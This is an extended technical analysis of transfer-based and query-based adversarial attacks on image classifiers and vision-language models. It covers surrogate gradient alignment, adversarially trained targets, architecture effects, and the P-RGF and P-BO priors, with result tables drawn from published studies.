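The AutoAttack figure for the standard ResNet-50 follows from the 0.00% robust accuracy that RobustBench lists for it. Two other figures are less certain. The paper gives 79% for Square both here and in a passage about a budget of 16/255, and it gives LGV's success on the robust ResNet-50 as 2.92% in one set of results and 1.33% in another. Neither uncertainty changes the pattern. The fall in LGV's success from 87.39% to 2.17%, mentioned earlier, is a looser comparison because it compares a standard ResNet-50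 with a robust ResNet-18 and uses a WideResNet-101-2 as the surrogate.

Adversarial training cut AutoAttack's success rate on ResNet-50 by a factor of about 2.3, to 43.84%, and cut LGV's by a factor of 31. LGV succeeded about nine tenths as often as AutoAttack on the standard model, but only 7% as often on the robust ResNet-50 and 4% as often on Swin-L. BASES reached 6% of AutoAttack's rate on the robust ResNet-50 and 5% on Swin-L, while Square reached 37% and 33%.

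Architecture cannot explain the gap on the ResNets. LGV changed the predictions of a robust WideResNet-50-2, which has the same architecture as its surrogate, on only 2.58% of images. With the same surrogate, it changed the predictions of a standard ResNet-50, a different network from the same family, on 90.11%. Within a family, at least, a difference in training lowers the attack's success rate far more than a difference in architecture.

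More computation didn't help much either. With four times the usual number of iterations, BASES reached 2.56% on the robust ResNet-50 and TREMBA reached 5.24%. A larger perturbation helped more, but LGV reached only 15.45% at 16/255, compared with 90.11% on the standard model at 4/255. If the linear approximation holds at this distance, a budget four times as large makes up for a fourfold combined drop in alignment and gradient length, so the drop must be more than fourfold for most images.

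### Why success rates do not give α

It is tempting to read LGV's 7% of AutoAttack's rate as a measure of alignment. The problem is that an attack counts as a success only when it raises the loss by enough to change the answer. Call that amount m. Under an ℓ2 budget, where the linear argument is simplest, a white-box attack succeeds when ε · ‖∇f(x)‖ exceeds m, and a transfer attack when ε · α · ‖∇f(x)‖ does. So the transfer attack succeeds where

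α > r, with r = m / (ε · ‖∇f(x)‖)

The threshold r is the fraction of the white-box gain that an attack needs to succeed on a given image. The success rate is the fraction of images where α exceeds r, so it depends as much on r as on α.

Suppose r is spread evenly between 0 and 0.05 for a standard target, which has long gradients, and between 0 and 1 for a robust target, counting only the images that a white-box attack can fool. A surrogate with an α of 0.045 on every image would then fool the standard target on 90% of images and the robust target on 4.5% of the images that the white-box attack can fool. The numbers are invented, but these success rates are close to LGV's results, even though α is the same for both targets. Dividing by AutoAttack's success rate does not remove the effect of shorter gradients, because they reduce the success of an attack that makes only a twentieth of the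 white-box progress far more than that of an attack that makes all of it.

Attack success rates also depend on whether they include images that the target already misclassified before the attack. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) includes them. With a standard ResNet-50 as surrogate and a budget of 16/255, a plain iterative attack scored 36.5% on VGG-16 and 39.7% on an adversarially trained model. A stronger attack, GRA, scored 84.6% and 49.7%. The plain attack scored higher on the robust model than on VGG-16, but many of its successes there may be images that the model gets wrong without any attack. The robust ResNet-50 on RobustBench misclassifies 36% of unaltered ImageNet images.

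Two comparisons in Djilani and colleagues' work show more clearly that the surrogate's direction is also part of the problem. Square, like LGV, makes only part of the progress a white-box attack makes, so shorter gradients should hurt both roughly equally. LGV was ahead of Square on the standard ResNet-50, but Square succeeded 5.5 times as often as LGV on the robust ResNet-50 and 8.4 times as often on Swin-L. Square can adapt to the target's responses and LGV can't, but TREMBA also adapts, using about 4,000 model calls per image. With a generator trained on standard models, its success rate on the robust ResNet-50 was only 3.56%.

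The cleaner comparison keeps the target fixed and changes only the surrogate. When Djilani and colleagues replaced the standard surrogates with robust ones, most attacks succeeded several times as often against the same robust targets, whose gradients were no larger than before. So gradient direction is part of the reason standard surrogates fail, although neither comparison shows how far α fell.

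### Smoothing the surrogate's gradient

If fine local variation in the surrogate's gradient were the main problem, smoothing should restore much of an attack's success. Djilani and colleagues report results for two kinds of smoothing, although they didn't set out to test this.

VMI-FGSM modifies MI-FGSM, an iterative attack with momentum, by correcting the gradient using the gradients at several nearby images. The correction raised the success rate from 57.77% to 66.79% on the standard ResNet-50 and from 1.68% to 1.89% on the robust one. The proportional gain was slightly smaller on the robust model.

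TI-FGSM blurs the gradient across neighbouring pixels. This implementation also resizes the image at random, as DI-FGSM does, so comparing the two attacks mostly isolates the effect of the blur. The blur cut success on the standard ResNet-50 from 71.31% to 43.59%, but it raised success on the robust ResNet-50 from 2.20% to 2.81% and helped on all eight targets that rely on adversarial training alone. Some of these differences are only a few images, but the direction is consistent. This suggests that robust targets respond to broader patterns than standard ones do, and it agrees with the report by Cheng and colleagues that a smoothed surrogate gradient works better against defended classifiers. The gains are still far too small to make a standard surrogate useful against these targets.

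### A robust model with a standard part

One defence keeps some of what a standard surrogate can exploit because it combines an adversarially trained network with one that had standard training. It uses a nonlinear mixture of the outputs of two large networks, ConvNeXtV2-L and Swin-L. The mixture ranks second on RobustBench among the models that Djilani and colleagues tested, and AutoAttack succeeded on 25.48% of images, slightly fewer than for the top-ranked Swin-L.

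Attacks from standard surrogates did better against the mixture than against that Swin-L. MI-FGSM succeeded on 2.03% of images against the mixture and 0.56% against Swin-L, while BASES succeeded on 4.77% and 1.26%. Both attacks also did better against the mixture than against the robust ResNet-50 (1.68% and 2.83%), even though AutoAttack fools the ResNet-50 far more often. Djilani and colleagues suggest that the mixture's standard component is responsible. This is plausible because a mixture's gradient combines its components' gradients, and a standard surrogate can align with the standard part.

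The effect of blurring supports their suggestion. Blurring lowered success against the mixture by about a third, from 2.65% to 1.76%, much as it lowered success against the standard ResNet-50 by about two fifths. The mixture was the only one of the nine defended targets on which blurring made the attack less successful. But the mixture was weaker than the older robust models only at small budgets. At 16/255, MI-FGSM fooled the mixture on 6.23% of images and the robust ResNet-50 on 11.24%. The mixture was still easier to fool than Swin-L, which MI-FGSM fooled on 3.43%.

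## Alignment between unlike architectures

Two standard classifiers can have poorly aligned gradients even though neither had adversarial training. Some misalignment appears whenever two networks start from different random weights, so the effect of architecture is only the further drop that comes from building them differently. The chain rule shows where such a drop could arise. For a network with L layers,

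∇f(x) = J₁ᵀ J₂ᵀ ⋯ J_Lᵀ s

Here s is the gradient of the loss with respect to the class scores, J_l is the matrix of derivatives of layer l's outputs with respect to its inputs, and ᵀ transposes a matrix. Backpropagation multiplies from right to left, so the first layer's matrix is applied last, and every input gradient is a linear combination of that matrix's rows.

### Strides and patch grids

In a convolutional network these patterns are the first layer's filters. Each first-layer unit takes input from a small window of the image, and the backward pass adds a multiple of the unit's filter to that window. Networks often shrink the image by spacing the windows several pixels apart, a distance called the stride. ResNet-50 starts with filters 7 pixels wide at a stride of 2, so along each axis pixels alternate between lying in three windows and lying in four. In two dimensions a pixel lies in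 9, 12 or 16 windows, depending only on its position. The gradient therefore tends to carry a faint pattern that repeats every two pixels, unless the learned filters cancel it.

Spatial frequency, measured in cycles per pixel, gives a more general description. The finest pattern an image can hold alternates from one pixel to the next, at 0.5 cycles per pixel. Backpropagation through a layer of stride s copies the coarse gradient into frequency bands around the multiples of 1/s, and the layer's filters weaken those copies by an amount that depends on their weights. A stride of 2 puts the copy around 0.5, in the finest detail.

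ResNet-50 also uses max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each window. The backward pass sends the whole gradient to that value's position. This position depends on the learned filters, so two networks spread their gradients over different pixels. Max-pooling also adds fine, irregular detail to the gradients.

A vision transformer cuts the image into squares, usually 16 × 16 pixels, and multiplies each one by the same learned matrix to produce a vector called a token. This is a convolution whose stride equals its width. The windows don't overlap, so nothing smooths the seams between squares in the input gradient. The spectral copies that the stride creates in that gradient sit at multiples of 1/16 cycles per pixel, from 0.0625 up to 0.5. A ResNet's overlapping windows blur its seams at that spacing, so its gradient is unlikely to match a transformer's at those frequencies.

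The patch matrix can also limit which gradients are possible. ViT-B/32 maps each square of 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers, to a token with only 768 entries, so its gradient within a square is always a linear combination of 768 patterns. If a target's gradient were spread evenly over all 3,072 dimensions, only a quarter of its squared norm would lie in the span of those patterns, and α could not exceed 0.5. Measured cosines between different networks are usually far lower than that, so this limit does not explain them. ViT-B/16 has no such limit, because its squares and tokens both have 768 entries.

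### Skip connections and attention

A residual block in a ResNet computes a correction F(z) and adds it to its input z, which reaches the sum through a skip connection. The block's factor in the chain rule is therefore I + J_Fᵀ, where I is the identity matrix and J_F is the Jacobian of F. Multiplying out the 16 blocks of ResNet-50 gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536 terms, one for each combination of blocks passed through or skipped. Terms that pass through many blocks multiply many matrices specific to that network's weights, while terms that skip most blocks pass the upper layers' gradient down almost unchanged. VGG-16 has no skip connections, so its gradient is a single product through every layer. Residual blocks add detail at the resolution of their own feature maps, which is fine in early blocks and coarse in late ones. Skip connections don't change the resolution, so they create no frequency band of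 their own.

Yan, Guo and Zhang (2019), in *Subspace Attack*, used this structure to get many gradients from one ResNet. Their attack probes the target along the gradients of a few surrogates, randomly dropping hidden units and whole residual blocks before computing each gradient. They found that most of the resulting gradients were linearly independent. Linear independence is easily satisfied in thousands of dimensions, so the effect on attacks is better evidence that part of a gradient is specific to one network. With surrogates trained on only 2,000 images, dropping up to half of the hidden units cut the attack's failure rate on CIFAR-10 from 9.6% to 0.3%. But those surrogates were AlexNet and VGG networks, which have no residual blocks, so the result is weak evidence about skip connections.

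Attention, which lets a transformer's patches exchange information, computes the output for token i as Σⱼ aᵢⱼ V zⱼ, where zⱼ is the j-th token, V is a learned matrix, and the weights aᵢⱼ are computed from the image itself. In the backward pass, token j receives Σᵢ aᵢⱼ Vᵀ gᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient arriving at output i, plus a term for the change in the weights. A patch that many others attend to therefore tends to receive a large gradient, even if those patches are far away. Two models that attend to different parts of an image concentrate their gradients in different places. Because these differences are between whole patches, they can misalign even the low frequencies of the gradients, where strides have little effect.

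Results in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) suggest that some of a transformer's internal gradient is specific to that model. With Visformer-S as surrogate, a momentum attack at 8/255 fooled ViT-B/16 on 18.5% of images and ResNet-101 on 25.0%. TGR, an attack that damps extreme values as the gradient passes back through the transformer, raised these rates to 30.3% and 50.4%. Both attacks fooled Visformer-S almost every time, so the extreme values contributed little that transferred to the other models. Visformer mixes attention with convolution, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

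### Input resizing

Surrogates and targets often take images of different sizes. If the target takes 299 × 299 pixels and the surrogate 224 × 224, the attacker shrinks the image, computes the surrogate's gradient and maps it back to full size. If R is the matrix that shrinks the image x and f_s is the surrogate's loss, the prior is Rᵀ∇f_s(Rx). This vector has at most 150,528 degrees of freedom out of 268,203. It holds no real information above about 0.37 cycles per pixel, so it cannot capture the finest detail in the target's gradient.

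Resizing and cropping can also shift the gradient by a pixel or less. If two models had identical gradients except for a shift of d pixels, their cosine would be

α = Σ_f P(f) · cos(2πfd)

where P(f) is the share of the squared gradient norm at frequency f along the direction of the shift. A shift of one pixel keeps 95% of the agreement at 0.05 cycles per pixel and none of it at 0.25. At 0.5 cycles per pixel it reverses the sign. A small shift is therefore harmless to the coarse part of the gradient, but it makes the finest part misleading.

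Random resizing reduces this dependence on exact position because the attacker follows only gradient directions that persist when the pixel grid changes. Against Djilani and colleagues' standard ResNet-50, DI-FGSM had a success rate about 14 percentage points higher than MI-FGSM, which doesn't resize the image. The surrogate came from the same family as the target, so part of the gradient seems to depend on the exact pixel grid even between similar architectures.

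### Which frequencies models share

Strides, pooling and shifts all put most of the surrogate-specific component at high frequencies. Gao and colleagues hold the same view of vision transformers, that models trained on the same data rely on similar low and middle frequencies but respond differently to high ones. They cite earlier studies for this and did not measure it themselves.

Other evidence suggests that models share some of the fine detail in their gradients. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, damped the high frequencies of surrogate gradients when attacking models that describe images in words. Average success over six targets rose from 62.8% to 69.0% at the best damping setting but fell to 53.5% at the strongest. The blurring results of Djilani and colleagues also suggest shared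 fine detail for standard targets. The high frequencies may be specific to a family of models more than to a single network. If so, a filter helps only when the surrogate and the target come from different families.

### Transfer between convolutional networks and transformers

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues shows how much less often transferred attacks succeed against transformers than against convolutional networks. They generated every attack on a standard ResNet-50, with ten steps and a budget of 16/255, and tested the resulting images on three other convolutional networks and four transformers.

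| Attack on ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | MobileNet-v2 | Inception-v3 | ViT | PiT | Visformer | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM (plain iterative) | 36.5% | 33.6% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 11.7% | 14.4% | 15.7% |
| MI-FGSM (momentum) | 57.9% | 53.4% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 22.5% | 26.2% | 28.1% |
| PI-FGSM (patch-wise) | 74.9% | 59.2% | 57.9% | 16.3% | 16.9% | 25.3% | 20.6% |
| VMI-FGSM (nearby gradients) | 70.8% | 66.9% | 57.3% | 31.9% | 47.0% | 54.5% | 53.5% |
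| GRA | 84.6% | 83.5% | 81.9% | 46.3% | 61.9% | 72.9% | 70.9% |

The plain attack averaged 29.3% on the convolutional networks and 12.3% on the transformers, counting images that the target already misclassified.

ViT was the hardest target for every attack in the table. It keeps the same patch grid throughout, whereas the other three transformers shrink their feature maps in stages, as a ResNet does. The ordering is consistent with a structural explanation, but four targets are too few to establish one.

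VMI-FGSM raised MI-FGSM's average on the transformers from 22.8% to 46.7%, but on the convolutional networks only from 49.6% to 65.0%. This suggests that transformers share even less of the ResNet's fine local variation than other convolutional networks do. PI-FGSM, which spreads any change that exceeds the budget onto neighbouring pixels, averaged 64.0% on the convolutional networks, about the same as VMI-FGSM, but 19.8% on the transformers, less than MI-FGSM. A change that improves transfer between convolutional networks therefore need not raise α against a transformer.

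The results in the other direction are less clear-cut. With Visformer-S as surrogate, Gao and colleagues' momentum attack averaged a 25.9% success rate on five other transformers and 27.6% on four undefended convolutional networks. GNS-HFA, a stronger attack, averaged 59.0% and 67.3%. Both attacks did better on the convolutional targets, although Gao and colleagues describe a drop there. Those targets were mostly older Inception models, which may be easier to fool. Visformer also contains convolutions, so classing it as a transformer is little help in predicting which targets its gradient will suit.

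### Projecting a gradient onto nine others

Yan and colleagues used a more direct measure of alignment than transfer rates. Their target was a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10, and their surrogates were AlexNet, four VGG networks and four ResNets. They scaled the target's gradient to length one, projected it onto the subspace spanned by the surrogates' gradients, and recorded the squared length of the remainder. They added the surrogates one at a time, from the deepest to the shallowest.

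If the surrogates' gradients are orthogonal to one another, this residual is

1 − (α₁² + α₂² + … + α_m²)

where αᵢ is the cosine between the i-th surrogate's gradient and the target's. For m random directions the expected residual is 1 − m/3,072, so nine of them leave 99.7% of the squared gradient norm unexplained. Yan and colleagues plotted their residuals without listing the values. The surrogates' gradients left less than random directions did, and attacks confined to the surrogates' subspace failed less often. Adding surrogates helped, as the formula predicts when each one contributes a different small part of the target's gradient.

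The finished attack, which also used random dropping, gained much less from extra surrogates. With VGG-19 alone, it needed 400 queries on average and failed on 0.6% of images. Using three VGG networks reduced these figures to 395 and 0.4%, and using four VGG networks and AlexNet reduced them to 392 and 0.3%. The extra surrogates added little because dropping units already gives each surrogate many gradients and the VGG networks have similar architectures.

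Surrogates from a different convolutional family were still useful on ImageNet. Yan and colleagues used three small ResNets, trained on 75,000 images, as surrogates. Compared with Bandits-TD, a query attack that uses no surrogate, their attack used 48% fewer queries on average against Inception-v3, 53% fewer against PNAS-Net, whose design came from an automated search, and 57% fewer against SENet-154. It also failed less often on all three targets.

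### Architecture or training recipe

Published networks that differ in architecture usually differ in training too. PiT, Swin and Visformer, for example, are normally trained with Mixup, Cutmix and label smoothing, which older ResNet and VGG models did not use. These techniques lowered gradient similarity in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, so some of the gap between convolutional networks and transformers in the 2026 benchmark could come from differences in training.

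Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, come closer to a controlled comparison, although only among convolutional networks. They trained all their CIFAR-10 models with the same code, using one schedule for the surrogates and a longer one for the targets. With a ResNet-18 surrogate and a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255), their momentum attack reduced the accuracy of a separately trained ResNet-18 to 15.6%, DenseNet-121 to 15.9%, SENet-18 to 16.0%, MobileNetV2 to 18.8% and GoogLeNet to 26.6%. Using the target's own architecture therefore gave the attack little advantage, and only GoogLeNet was clearly harder to fool.

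Changing when the surrogate's training stopped had a larger effect. Surrogates from an intermediate stage of training left GoogLeNet with 5.6% accuracy and the other four targets with less than 3%. On ImageNet, however, architecture mattered more. A fully trained ResNet-18 surrogate left ResNet-18 with 4.4% accuracy and the closely related SENet-18 with 5.5%, but the other three targets kept 15.1% to 24.1%. Stopping training early lowered these figures by only 2 to 6 points.

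Miller and Vosoughi also computed the cosine between each surrogate's and target's gradients on clean images throughout training. Attacks transferred better between pairs with higher cosines, but the cosine often stayed high after transfer had started to decline. A regression on the cosine and the curvature of the surrogate's loss, with a constant for each surrogate architecture, explained 68% of the variation in accuracy after the attack. ResNet-18 had the lowest curvature at every stage and was the best surrogate on average. Some architectures may therefore be better surrogates partly because their loss is smoother, which α at the clean image doesn't measure.

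The training data can matter even when the architectures stay the same. Yan and colleagues trained the same AlexNet and VGG surrogates on three sets of images and, without random dropping, attacked the same wide residual network:

| Surrogates' training images | Average queries | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (the target's own training set) | 59 | 1.4% |
| 10,000 (other images) | 239 | 3.2% |
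| 2,000 (other images) | 519 | 9.6% |

The number of queries rose almost ninefold with no change in architecture. The surrogates' training sets differ in size and in whether the target trained on the same images, so we can't tell from this experiment which difference matters more. The amount of data mattered less for Demontis and colleagues' surrogates, but their task was much easier.

Vision-language models, which learn to match pictures with captions, allow a comparison that includes transformers. CLIP has one version with a transformer image encoder and another with a convolutional one, both trained by the same general method. ALBEF and TCL also use transformer image encoders, but they have a different training objective from CLIP and combine images and text more closely. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) attacked all four models in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language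 Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*.

The first plots show the cosine between the input gradients of the CLIP transformer and those of each target. Each plot covers perturbations built on the real image, on random noise, and on the average of all images in the dataset. All three were then added to the real image. Against ALBEF and TCL, perturbations built on the real image gave higher cosines than those built on noise or the average image. The noise and average-image perturbations gave higher cosines against the convolutional CLIP than against ALBEF or TCL. Part of the gradient therefore seems to depend more on the model family than on the image's content, and the two CLIP models share this part although their image encoders have different architectures.

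The success rates of SGA, one of the attacks in the comparison, show the roles of family and encoder more clearly. They are the share of correctly matched images for which the attack displaced the right caption from first place:

| Surrogate | ALBEF | TCL | CLIP (transformer) | CLIP (convolutional) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | 99.9% | 87.4% | 37.1% | 39.9% |
| TCL | 92.7% | 100.0% | 37.0% | 41.4% |
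| CLIP (transformer) | 22.8% | 25.3% | 100.0% | 53.7% |
| CLIP (convolutional) | 15.4% | 18.4% | 38.8% | 99.9% |

Against ALBEF, replacing the TCL surrogate with the CLIP transformer lowered the transfer rate by 70 points, although all three models use transformers for images. Switching from CLIP's transformer to its convolutional version lowered it by only another 7 points. Against the CLIP transformer, the convolutional CLIP did about as well as a surrogate as ALBEF and TCL, so sharing a training method helped about as much as sharing a type of image encoder. With plain PGD, the CLIP family had no such advantage. Examples made on ALBEF (14.3%), TCL (14.6%) and the CLIP transformer (13.5%) fooled the convolutional CLIP at nearly the same rate. ALBEF and TCL are similar in design as well as training, so the high transfer rates between them can't be attributed to training alone.

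Yu and colleagues then tried to remove the family-specific part of the gradient. At each step, their attack optimises a second perturbation on a nearly blank image, computes the surrogate's gradient with that perturbation added to the real image, and subtracts most of the main gradient's component in that direction. With ALBEF as the surrogate, this correction raised the attack's success rate from 56.9% to 70.1% against the CLIP transformer and from 59.3% to 70.9% against the convolutional CLIP. All seven correction strengths they tested improved success on both CLIP models. Against TCL, a close relative of ALBEF, success fell slightly, from 93.3% to 91.9%. The removed direction was therefore of some use against a close relative but of little use against models from another family.

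## When a surrogate prior is worse than no prior

Differences in architecture or training lower α, which makes the surrogate's gradient less useful. That alone cannot make an attack worse than using no prior, because the attacker can ignore the gradient and only query the target. An attack gets worse when it relies on a poor gradient as if it were good. The damage therefore depends on the attack as well as the surrogate, and it can occur even when both models are standard.

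### Testing for a misleading prior

A prior is misleading for a given method if the method does worse with it than without it at the same query budget. For P-RGF, the version without the prior is RGF. Square's lead over LGV and TREMBA on robust targets does not show that their priors are misleading in this sense, because Square differs from them in more than the absence of a surrogate.

Published results can make it hard to compare attacks with and without a surrogate prior, because most papers report a success rate and an average query count taken only over successful attacks. An attack that fails on the difficult images can therefore have a lower average than one that eventually succeeds on them. One way to combine the two figures is to count each failed attack as using the full query limit, as it normally does.

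### Too much weight on a weak gradient

P-RGF draws each probe direction as

u = √λ · v + √(1 − λ) · r

where v is the surrogate's gradient scaled to length one, r is a random unit vector at right angles to v, and the prior weight λ is the share of the probe's squared length that lies along v. Putting these directions into the theorem for the estimate quality Q gives

gᵀCg = λα² + (1 − λ)(1 − α²)/(D − 1)

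gᵀC²g = λ²α² + (1 − λ)²(1 − α²)/(D − 1)²

Suppose that the target is Inception-v3, so D is 268,203, and that the attacker uses 50 probes and a surrogate with an α of 0.005. This surrogate is more than twice as well aligned as a typical random direction. With λ fixed at 0.5, gᵀCg is about 1.44 × 10⁻⁵ and gᵀC²g is about 6.25 × 10⁻⁶, so

Q ≈ (1.44 × 10⁻⁵)² / (0.98 × 6.25 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.02 × 1.44 × 10⁻⁵) ≈ 3.2 × 10⁻⁵

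With the prior, the square root of Q, roughly the cosine between the estimated and true gradients, is 0.0057, compared with 0.0137 for plain RGF using the same 50 probes. The attack with the prior makes about 42% as much progress per step, and its 50 probes recover only as much of the gradient as 9 random ones would.

The slope along each probe is proportional to α + r · g, where g is the target's gradient scaled to length one. Here α is 0.005 and r · g is typically about 0.002, so all 50 probes mostly measure the slope along v. Their average points within about 9 degrees of v, so the attacker has used 50 queries to get back almost the same direction that the surrogate supplied without any queries.

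The same calculation for other values of α gives the following root qualities, all of which compare with 0.0137 for plain RGF:

| Alignment α | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0133 | 0.0097 |
| 0.002 | 0.0129 | 0.0038 |
| 0.005 | 0.0121 | 0.0057 |
| 0.01 | 0.0132 | 0.0103 |
| 0.02 | 0.0195 | 0.0200 |
| 0.05 | 0.0436 | 0.0496 |

With λ at 0.5, the prior is misleading whenever α is below about 0.0135. With λ at 0.05, the threshold is about 0.011 and the worst loss is much smaller, but so is the gain when the surrogate is good. An α of exactly zero does less damage than an α of 0.002, which is about what a random direction would have. The parts of the probes that lie along v mostly cancel in the average when the slope along v is zero, but when the slope is small and nonzero, they add up and outweigh the useful part of the estimate.

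A surrogate with an α of 0.005 is not harmful in itself. The best weight λ for it is about 0.009, which gives a root quality of 0.0138, so an attacker using that weight would gain almost nothing and lose nothing. P-RGF normally sets λ at each step from its measurement of α.

### Fixed weights on standard targets

Cheng and colleagues (2019) also ran P-RGF with the weight fixed, both in the full image space and on the coarse 50 × 50 grid. They used the same 1,000 ImageNet images, ResNet-152 surrogate and limit of 10,000 queries as in their main experiments. The table gives the average number of queries, with success rates in brackets.

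| Target | Search space | No prior | λ = 0.05 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | full | 1,309 (97.7%) | 1,021 (97.8%) | 1,119 (96.5%) |
| VGG-16 | full | 749 (99.8%) | 624 (99.7%) | 710 (97.8%) |
| ResNet-50 | full | 673 (99.6%) | 511 (99.3%) | 635 (98.7%) |
| Inception-v3 | coarse grid | 910 (99.1%) | 754 (99.1%) | 1,047 (98.2%) |
| VGG-16 | coarse grid | 372 (100.0%) | 359 (99.9%) | 634 (99.7%) |
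| ResNet-50 | coarse grid | 429 (99.7%) | 379 (99.8%) | 552 (99.5%) |

On the coarse grid, a weight of 0.5 made the prior misleading for all three targets. The attack needed 15% more queries on Inception-v3, 29% more on ResNet-50 and 70% more on VGG-16, and it succeeded slightly less often on each. ResNet-50 belongs to the same family as the surrogate, so a similar architecture did not prevent the harm.

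In the full space with λ at 0.5, the published average number of queries fell on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, but so did the success rate. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, the prior raised the average from about 768 queries per image to 914 on VGG-16 and from 710 to 757 on ResNet-50. It lowered the average only on Inception-v3, from 1,509 to 1,430.

The surrogate was the same in both search spaces, so its alignment at the start of each attack was too. But the coarse grid made the attack without the prior much more efficient. If the grid's patterns hold a quarter of the gradient's squared norm, the α at which a weight of 0.5 breaks even rises from 0.0135 to about 0.040. Consistent with this, the grid helped plain RGF most on VGG-16, then ResNet-50, then Inception-v3, and the harm from the fixed prior followed the same order, though three targets can't establish a pattern.

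### A whole loss function as the prior

P-BO needs much more from a surrogate than methods that use only its gradient, because it relies on the surrogate's loss over the whole region that the perturbation budget allows. In *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior*, Cheng, Miao and colleagues (2024) argue for this approach because a gradient describes the surrogate only near one image.

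Bayesian optimization models the target's loss over that region with a Gaussian process, which gives each image x an expected loss μ(x) and an uncertainty s(x). A kernel function sets how strongly a result at one image affects the expected loss at another. Each step queries the image with the highest μ(x) + β · s(x) and updates the model with the result. The parameter β controls how much the attack favours images whose loss is more uncertain.

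Without a surrogate, the expected loss starts at zero everywhere. P-BO starts it at the surrogate's loss f′. After T queries it becomes

μ(x) = f′(x) + k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − y′)

where y and y′ list the target's and the surrogate's losses at the queried images, K holds the kernel's value for every pair of those images, and k(x) holds its values between x and each of them. The queries therefore teach the model only the difference f − f′. If the two losses are equal, there is nothing left to learn. If they are very different, the difference can be harder to learn than the target's loss would have been.

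Cheng and colleagues (2024) make this precise with a bound on regret. The regret of one query is the gap between the highest loss within the perturbation budget and the loss at the queried image. The total R_T over T queries satisfies

R_T ≤ ‖f − f′‖ · √( 8Tγ_T / log(1 + τ⁻²) )

Here τ² is a small noise variance that the model assumes in each score, and γ_T depends on the kernel and the number of queries but not on either model's loss. The kernel defines the norm ‖·‖, which is larger for functions that take larger values or change more quickly. The best of the T queries falls short of the highest possible loss by at most R_T/T.

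The proof first shows that the true loss at any image x differs from μ(x) by at most ‖f − f′‖ · s(x). If β equals ‖f − f′‖, the score μ(x) + β · s(x) is therefore never below the true loss. The attack chooses the image with the highest score, which is at least the highest possible loss, so the regret of the query is at most 2‖f − f′‖ · s(x). Each query also reduces the uncertainty s(x), which limits the sum of the squared uncertainties, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns that limit into the bound.

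The same argument without a surrogate gives ‖f‖ in place of ‖f − f′‖. The prior therefore tightens the bound only if ‖f − f′‖ is smaller than ‖f‖. Expanding the square gives

‖f − f′‖² = ‖f‖² + ‖f′‖² − 2ρ · ‖f‖ · ‖f′‖

where ρ is the correlation between the two losses, meaning their inner product divided by the product of their norms. If the norms are equal, the right-hand side is 2(1 − ρ)‖f‖², which is smaller than ‖f‖² only when ρ exceeds 0.5. At a correlation of 0.1, the prior makes the bound about 34% looser than it would be with no prior.

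For linear losses and the kind of kernel P-BO uses, ρ equals the gradient alignment α, so the thresholds for P-BO and RGF can be compared directly. On an Inception-v3 input, a surrogate gradient beats 50 random probes once α passes 0.0137, which is 36 times lower than P-BO's threshold of 0.5. At an α of 0.5, the gradient would help RGF as much as about 89,000 random queries, but the surrogate would not improve P-BO's bound. RGF can benefit from a weak gradient because it uses only the gradient's direction and measures the slope along it. P-BO with a weight of 1 adopts the surrogate's loss at full scale, including the parts unrelated to the target.

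Scaling f′ down lowers the required correlation ρ. If f and f′ have equal norms and P-BO uses λf′ instead of f′, the prior tightens the bound whenever ρ exceeds λ/2.

These statements concern an upper bound, so a looser bound does not prove that the attack will do worse. The experiments also fixed β at 3 instead of setting it to ‖f − f′‖, which an attacker can't know. Still, the bound suggests that giving the prior full weight should hurt the attack on ImageNet, where the gradients of different models have low cosine similarity.

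### P-BO on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Cheng and colleagues (2024) attacked three standard ImageNet targets with a ResNet-152 surrogate and at most 1,000 queries per image on 1,000 images. They compared Bayesian optimization without a surrogate, P-BO with λ fixed at 1, and P-BO with an adaptive λ. The table shows the success rates of these methods and of RGF and P-RGF, which they ran on the same targets with the same surrogate.

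| Target | No prior | P-BO, λ = 1 | P-BO, adaptive λ | RGF | P-RGF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 89.2% | 60.8% | 91.4% | 54.5% | 72.9% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 97.8% | 78.7% | 98.7% | 65.2% | 84.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 77.5% | 43.9% | 83.6% | 44.2% | 52.7% |

The surrogate prior with a fixed weight of 1 lowered P-BO's success rate by 19 to 34 points, with the largest loss on ViT-B/16, the only transformer. The same surrogate raised P-RGF's success rate on all three targets, so it contained information that P-BO failed to use at that weight. The contrast is partly due to P-RGF adapting its weight. With an adaptive weight, the prior also raised P-BO's success rate, but only by 1 to 6 points.

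The fixed prior probably misled the attack on only some images. Half of its successes against MobileNet-v2 took 26 queries or fewer, so it had fooled the model on about 39% of all images by then. Bayesian optimization without a surrogate needed 85 queries to fool the same model on about 49% of images. The attack with the surrogate may therefore have been ahead at a budget of 26 queries and well behind at 1,000.

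Changing the surrogate reduced the harm without removing it. In a version of the attack that searches a smaller space, Bayesian optimization without a prior succeeded on 94.1% of images against Inception-v3, 98.2% against MobileNet-v2 and 86.7% against ViT-B/16. With λ at 1, these were the results for four surrogates:

| Surrogate, λ = 1 | Inception-v3 | MobileNet-v2 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
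| ResNet-152 | 85.4% | 86.8% | 67.5% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 81.8% | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 72.9% | 79.4% | 58.7% |
| Swin | 84.5% | 89.8% | 76.4% |

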